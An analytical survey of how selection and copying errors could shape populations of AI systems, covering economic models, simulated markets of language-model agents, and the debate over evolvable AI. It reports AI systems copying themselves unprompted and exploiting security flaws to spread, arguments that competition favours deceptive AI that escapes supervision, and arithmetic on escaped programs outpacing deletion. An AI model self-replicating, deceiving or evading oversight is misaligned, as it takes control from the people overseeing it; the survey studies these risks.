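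This certainty matters in the triangular case too. Suppose a regulator destroys every machine with a count above 1.095, even though ordinary machines sometimes give counts up to 1.1. The growth formula then becomes h × G(1.095 − h). Its highest value is almost exactly 1, for a machine that makes 1.005 copies, so no variant can grow. About one machine in 200 goes to waste, and consumption is about 1% below its best level.

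A competitive market wouldn't adopt this rule by itself. Each buyer believes, almost certainly correctly, that a machine with a count of 1.097 is fine, so none has a reason to reject it. The benefit of rejecting such machines goes to everyone in later generations. On this reading, the model describes an ordinary externality, like pollution, as much as a problem with noisy information.

### What the proof covers and what it assumes

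Ely and Szentes prove that small variants can invade the efficient market if the error tapers off, and that no variant can invade the market with zero consumption. They don't model how the economy would move from the first market to the second. Their stability analysis covers variants too rare to change prices, so it can't show what people do once consumption has fallen by a quarter.

The results depend most on the assumption that, apart from rare errors, each machine puts an exact copy of its software on all the hardware it makes, and that nobody ever rewrites that software. If firms reinstalled the original software on a random 1% of machines each generation, the fastest variant in the triangular example with a maximum error of 0.1 would shrink instead of growing by 0.5%. Even if all machines looked alike, reinstalling the software on 30% of them each generation would be enough to make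 the fastest variant shrink, because 1.41 × 0.7 is just below 1.

Reinstalling works only if people have kept a good original and are willing to go back to it. Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI systems that help train their successors. Each generation of these systems has new software, so restoring an old version would mean giving up the improvements made since.

The economy also has no testing body or regulator, and its firms consider only their own profit. All these omissions favour the variants, although the assumption that people can always cut off a machine's electricity works against them. Ely and Szentes expect that more complicated software would only have more ways to invade, but they don't consider new ways for people to catch it.

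Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, an economics blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes. One is to have costs rise as machines multiply, which would make further copying harder. This could limit how far a variant spreads, but it wouldn't stop the variant from getting started, because a rare variant hasn't raised costs yet. The post also suggests better contracts between people and machines. Contracts would help if software responded to rewards, but a machine in this model follows the same rule whatever it is offered. The post further suggests that variants could grow at the expense of other machines instead of people. This is already partly true in the model, since all machines compete for the same electricity.

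In *The Selfish Machine*, Ely and Szentes contrast their approach with that of Hendrycks (2023), whose *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* focuses on AI's possible evolutionary advantage over people. They find that argument unconvincing as it stands. Machines in their economic model never compete with people directly.

### Hadfield and Koh on prices and institutions

In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh read the model as a failure of the price system. They call it a "stark failure" of the first welfare theorem, in which all economic activity ends up as AI producing AI. The theorem says that under standard conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The December version no longer includes the "stark failure" passage.

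Their reading describes the outcome accurately but leaves out a step. When all machines look alike, the efficient equilibrium still exists and prices still support it. It fails because it can't survive a copying error. An economist who checked only whether the market could reach an efficient outcome would miss this problem.

The same chapter also discusses errors made by AI systems that shop on people's behalf. Hadfield and Koh argue that these errors needn't distort prices if markets are large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Copying errors can meet these conditions and still do harm, because each copy inherits the error, whereas a shopping error happens once. Suppose that half the machines make 0.99 copies each and half make 1.01, so the average is 1. If nobody can tell them apart, the machines that make 1.01 copies will be 88% of the total after 100 generations.

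Hadfield and Koh also discuss institutions that the model lacks. They expect governments to consider minimum standards for how companies train and test AI agents before deployment. Agents in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure might need the equivalent of an occupational licence, or have to work through approved platforms that monitor them. A register could link each agent to a person or company responsible for its actions and keep records of its past behaviour.

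In the model, a register of which machines run the same software might help more than a better count. The buyer sees only one noisy count for each machine and doesn't know which others share its software. If a register identified 400 machines with the same software, the average of their counts would be 20 times as precise as a single count. In the example with a maximum error of 0.1, an excess of 1% would then be easy to detect, because it would be about five times the typical error in the average. A test before sale could do even better if it revealed a machine's type exactly, since the economy would then be in the transparent case.

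Hadfield and Koh recognize that such institutions could be hard to build. AI agents might erase or falsify their records, and AI firms might game inspections as banks game stress tests. Making owners liable may not work either, since courts rarely hold people responsible for actions they couldn't have foreseen. This is a serious problem here because copying errors are unforeseeable almost by definition.

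### Why one type of machine hides the problem

Most models of automation, including those with self-replicating machines, have only one type of machine. Such a model can have too many or too few machines, but it cannot have one type of software spread faster than another.

Two economies can start with the same hardware, electricity and output, and with machines that make 1.1 copies on average, but develop differently. In the first, all machines are of type 1.1, so the average stays at 1.1. In the second, half are of type 1 and half are of type 1.2. For every 100 machines of each type, the next generation has 100 of type 1 and 120 of type 1.2, so the average rises to 1.109. It keeps rising until almost all machines are of type 1.2. A model that tracks only the average can't distinguish the two economies at the start.

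The failure requires both more than one type of machine and copying that owners don't control. If firms could choose the type of every new machine, they would choose the one that earns the most, and the result would again depend on profit. Korinek's model has machines that multiply, but it describes all of them with one growth equation, so their behaviour can't change through selection. GATE's capabilities improve through investment, but at any moment all its digital workers run equally good software. A growth model could include much faster technical progress than any of these and still leave out the problem, because doubling every machine's productivity doesn't make the machines differ from one another.

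## Simulated markets of learning AI agents, and whether real AI systems evolve

Ely and Szentes worked out what selection would do in an imagined economy. Researchers have since built small markets of AI agents (programs in which a language model makes decisions and acts on them) and recorded how the agents change. Only some of these markets involve selection, because a group of agents can improve without it.

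A group's average skill rises if its members learn, and also if better members replace worse ones. The population geneticist George Price published a formula in 1970 that separates the two effects:

Change in average skill = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is an agent's skill, and w is the number of successors it leaves in the next period, counting itself if it survives. W is the average of w, and d is the difference in skill between an agent and its successors. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures selection and is positive if more skilled agents leave more successors. The average E(w × d) measures learning, along with any changes made in copying.

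Suppose half the agents have a skill of 0.4 and half have 0.8, for an average of 0.6. If the weaker agents leave 0.5 successors each and the stronger ones leave 1.5, the average rises to 0.7, although no agent has learned anything. If every successor also gains 0.05 by learning, the average rises to 0.75. In a market that no agent enters or leaves, each agent has exactly one successor, itself, so all improvement comes from learning.

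### A job market with a choice between earning and training

Agents in traditional economic simulations follow fixed rules, such as always asking for 90% of a job's budget. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) instead use language models that can adapt. Their simulated market is called AI-Work. In each round, a platform posts jobs, each with a budget and a type of task. An agent can either bid for jobs or give up a round's income to train in one type of task.

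The platform ranks bids by the score

Reputation^0.6 × (Budget / Price)^0.4

with some random noise. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 can match a rival with 0.8 by asking for 65% of the rival's price. Reputation depends on the quality of past work, and quality depends on a skill level that no agent can see, even its own. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between an agent's skill and the maximum of 1. A skill of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.55 after one round and 0.76 after seven.

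Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models from 2025 against two fixed rules for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs a round and at most three jobs per agent. The "Specialist" rule goes through tasks in a fixed order and asks for 90% of the budget. The "Greedy" rule goes for the largest budgets and asks for 80%. These are averages over ten runs for some of the agents:

| Agent | Market share | Earnings | Rounds spent training | Winning bid as a share of the budget |
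|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | $727 | 2.9% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | $703 | 1.9% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | $494 | 13.0% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | $212 | 0% | 86% |
| Specialist (fixed rule) | 7.1% | $375 | 20.8% | 91% |
| Greedy (fixed rule) | 5.2% | $284 | 11.1% | 80% |

Seven of the eight models earned more than either rule. The models earned $534 on average and the rules $330.

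However, the two models that earned the most hardly trained, while the Specialist rule trained more than any model. Clients paid a flat fee regardless of the quality of the work, so an agent could do well by bidding low and winning often, as GPT-OSS-120B did. Low bids may also have helped it learn, since agents can gain skill from the jobs they win. The comparison is mostly evidence that flexible bidding beats two simple rules. A fixed rule with lower bids might have done much better than these two.

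Chiu and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a prompt that made it assess its own competitiveness, study its rivals and plan several rounds ahead. In markets of 16 agents, it won 14.3% of the work with this prompt and 9.7% with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. When job budgets fell to $1 in a simulated recession, agents with the special prompt trained in 25% of rounds, up from 9% in normal times, as a sensible firm would when it has little income to lose.

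The market's rules also affected training. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other and trained less. Late in the run, winning bids averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. Paying for quality instead of paying a flat fee roughly doubled the value clients received, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the platform's scale, and usually led to more training, so capability in this market depended partly on how buyers paid.

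AI-Work also departs from the human-parity assumption by letting an agent do several jobs at once, so the best-rated agents can take most of the work. In a separate test with 100 agents that chose at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64, because agents have a separate reputation for each type of work.

The simulated market has no selection, because the same agents stay in it from beginning to end and the language models behind them don't change. Each agent's skill is a number that the simulator raises towards a ceiling, so the market can't show whether learning by AI agents would continue without limit.

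### Agents that run out of energy

*AI Agent Economics* simulates AI agents that stop running when their energy reaches zero. Each of its 24 simulated worlds has six initially identical agents and lasts 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy and loses 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it calls its language model. It earns 14, 22 or 34 units for solving a cybersecurity task.

In the 12 main worlds, the average agent used about 1.9 units of energy a day on model calls, so its initial energy would have lasted about eight days without other income. The agents solved only 62 tasks in total and ran for an average of 11 days.

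The agents gave each other energy 86 times in these worlds, though never in two of them. Thirty-two of these gifts let the recipient meet a daily charge that it couldn't otherwise have met. In four further worlds, the researchers deleted the instruction to survive, and such help continued at about the same rate. When they let agents keep running at zero energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents still competed for tasks and made promises in return for votes.

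This makes it less likely that one line of the prompt produced the behaviour. But language models learn from human writing about debts, favours and elections, so the agents may have been repeating patterns from it even if the prompt gave them no economic goal.

Control over work also mattered, much as control over land did in Korinek's example. The agents elected a leader in all of the main worlds, but the leader had the power to assign tasks in only half of them. Giving leaders this power increased inequality in energy and work, and leaders gave themselves more of the tasks. It also reduced the number of days on which tasks went unassigned.

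These agents can adapt to events and die, but nobody replaces them and they leave no copies. Deaths alone can change the average agent in a group, but only until the group runs out of members. For traits to build up over generations, the survivors have to multiply.

### Agents that pay for the chance to act

The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre that studies natural and artificial intelligence, helped to build a simulated market of learning AI agents. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the market, which revives an idea from the 1990s by the computer scientist Eric Baum. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that finishes the problem also collects a reward if the answer is good.

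Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 4 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer pays 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 4 from the calculator, so it gains 2. The calculator also gains 2, and the checker gains 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6 while the other two still gain 2 each. But a checker that keeps losing money eventually goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the calculator. Money therefore gradually goes to the agents whose early steps lead to good answers, without anyone judging each step.

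Each agent has two prompts, which determine when it bids and what it does, and a fixed bid. All agents use the same language model, which is also fixed. Between problems, each agent pays rent, and the system removes any agent with a negative balance. New agents get either slightly altered versions of a rich agent's prompts or corrected versions of a bankrupt agent's prompts. Each new agent's bid is just above the highest competing bid, so the agent gets at least one chance to act.

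Improvement here comes from replacement. Qi and colleagues tested how much each part of the system contributed, using questions about companies' financial filings:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |
| The full market | 52.5% |
| No auction | 48.0% |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| No corrected copies of bankrupt agents | 26.0% |

Removing either source of new agents did far more damage than removing the auction, and the greatest damage came from no longer correcting failures. Such correction is hardly natural selection. In nature, an animal that starves before breeding leaves no offspring, but here a language model rewrites the failed prompt, more like an engineer repairing a broken machine.

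In the best-known result, a group's accuracy in mathematics rose from 15.9% to 57% in the best run, according to the institute's own account, *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026). A single agent that used the same model scored 51.9%. The group's average across runs was 43.9%, below the single agent's score but far above where the group started. The agents in the group could write only very short answers, which makes the improvement more impressive and the comparison harder to interpret.

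The agent with the most abilities did not always do best. Qi and colleagues added an agent to the financial market that could use every tool. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. *Diagon* (2026) describes a labour market with a simpler rule, which removes the poorest agent every six rounds and copies the wealthiest.

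### A market that bred wrong answers

Selection is easiest to see in the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. They have no memory and never learn how the market pays or whether their answers were right.

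Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and receives 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the other, accuracy doesn't matter, but each token the agent writes costs 1. New agents replace bankrupt ones, using rewritten versions of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

| | Start | End of the market that fines errors | End of the market that charges for tokens |
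|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 |
| Tokens per correct answer | about 840 | about 470 | about 1,600 |

(The last row simply divides the second by the first.)

In the market that charged for tokens, successful prompts contained lines such as "Do not write a single word". A model that doesn't write out its working makes more mistakes in long multiplication, so selection for brevity also favored prompts that led to more errors. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

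An economist who tracked only the price of an answer in that market would see it fall by almost half, even though the cost of a correct answer nearly doubled. The same gap separates Zhu's prices per token from the cost of a completed task, except that in the simulated market competition widened it.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced two agents a round at random, which leaves only the second part of Price's formula, the changes made in copying. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more thorough. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance. If it is real, rewriting may account for a good part of the improvement in the market that fined errors. The collapse in the other market is stronger evidence of selection, because it went in the opposite direction to this rise.

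The buyers in that market paid for wrong answers, which most customers wouldn't do for long, so the result is more relevant to work that is hard to check, such as advice or research summaries. It also shows that a population can act as if it had a goal even when its agents don't have one, since no agent in the experiment was trying to save money.

### Do deployed AI systems meet the conditions?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their differences, and some kinds must leave more descendants than others. The conditions don't require genes or living things.

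AI systems on the market already loosely meet the conditions for evolution. Companies sell many models, and customers adapt them with their own prompts and extra training. New versions inherit a lot from old ones, including code, data and sometimes the trained network itself. Models that do well get more use and more successors. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but adds that evolution also shapes languages, technologies and cultures. Meeting the conditions is therefore not alarming in itself.

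Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would favor dangerous AI systems. In his account, competing companies and armed forces adopt whichever systems perform best and supervise them less where supervision slows them down. The systems that spread would tend to be those that replace people, gain influence and deceive when deception helps them. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system persist in ways that harm people, whether or not the system intends anything. He expects people to lose control of these systems if they also become more intelligent than people.

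The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is from competition to selfishness. Competition favours whatever gets a system adopted, and customers often want systems that are obedient and honest. The argument holds only if there are enough cases where harmful traits help a system win and buyers either don't notice or don't mind because other people suffer the harm.

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, gave a related warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist known for his work on the "major transitions" of evolution, such as the step from single cells to multicelled life. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people choose which systems to copy, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems compete and spread with little oversight. By Open Forum's account, it argues that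 AI could evolve faster than living things because it does not depend on random mutations. A system could identify an ability it lacked and find code for it, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where some of this work was done, announced that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". The paper's proposals include controlling replication and changing selection pressures so that they work against deception, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. According to Open Forum, it is less clear that a new major transition has begun, since growth in size and complexity also happens in ordinary evolution.

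### The comparison with breeding

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, is the main reply. It accepts that AI may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argues that the process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent people direct more of it. Dog breeders have selected against attacks on humans for thousands of years, so most dogs are friendly. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most choose their own mates.

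In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this test to the methods that AI developers use to evolve prompts and models. He classes these methods as domestication because people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy. That label seems right for nearly all AI in use today. It also fits all the simulations above in which agents multiply, because researchers wrote the rules for which agents got copied.

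Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every act of reproduction in their simulated market, but the agents still became useless at arithmetic because the rule for reproduction rewarded something else. They chose that rule to demonstrate this problem. They also mention evidence that training models to win human approval makes them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. A breeder gets the traits that lead to selection and any others that come with them.

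Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that a breeder of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give it a million tasks a day, the fault appears about a hundred times a day. This is a practical version of the noisy count in Ely and Szentes's model.

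Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, but the two sides disagree about how close this is. The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. It acknowledges that this behaviour did not result from evolution.

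A population of escaped programs lasts only if they copy themselves faster than defenders delete them. Suppose each program makes one copy of itself a month, and defenders then delete 60% of the total. The population shrinks by 20% a month, because 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. If defenders delete only 40%, it grows by 20%. Selection would then favour the programs that were hardest to find, without any breeder choosing that trait. The copies would also need a steady supply of computing power that somebody else was paying for. Laboratory demonstrations of copying don't measure either the copying rate or the deletion rate.

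On timing, Müller and colleagues rely mostly on the principle that uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the damage could be irreversible, and on the shared "intuition" of several experts. That may be a good reason to act early, but it isn't evidence about when such a population might appear.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose criteria that are easier to check. They would assess whether a system can start new copies by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether these can change, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computing. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of descent, as breeders do. Most commercial systems would probably score high on persistence, change and reward. A system that could also start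 copies without permission would move from breeding towards evolution in the wild.

### What twenty agents can tell a growth economist

These experiments are useful mainly for checking whether a mechanism can work. They show that competition can change the average capability of AI agents while the underlying model stays the same, and that the direction of the change depends on what the market pays for. A growth model could use Price's formula to include such changes, giving capability one term for research and learning and another for the spread of some systems over others.

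The experiments can't show how large these terms are. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations with language models are mostly small and tightly constrained, often with only two agents in a market. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulates 100 agents over thousands of rounds of decisions, but that is still tiny compared with a real economy.

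In a small population, chance can hide weak selection. By a standard formula from population genetics, a variant that starts in one individual and has a 1% advantage eventually takes over a population of 20 about 6% of the time. A variant with no advantage does so 5% of the time, so it would take thousands of runs to tell them apart. In a population of a million, the chances are about 2% with the advantage and one in a million without it. The slight variants that matter most in Ely and Szentes's proof would therefore be nearly impossible to detect in a market of 20 agents, even if they would eventually dominate a real market.

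Short runs are a problem for a different reason. Prompts changed a lot in twenty-five rounds, but a prompt can only bring out abilities that the model already has, which Qi and colleagues recognise as a limit on their own system. Over decades, developers would also replace the models, and there is no reason to expect the gains from better prompts to continue at the same rate.

People also set the agents' goals, through prompts, rewards or the rules for bankruptcy, so we can't learn from the experiments whether a commercial system would develop a lasting interest in resources like that of Korinek's machines.

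The researchers also fix or cap the number of agents. Unlike Hanson's investors, the agents in these four main simulations can't use their earnings to buy computing power and enlarge the population, and no people work or own anything. The simulations therefore have no growth rate, human wage or labour share to measure.
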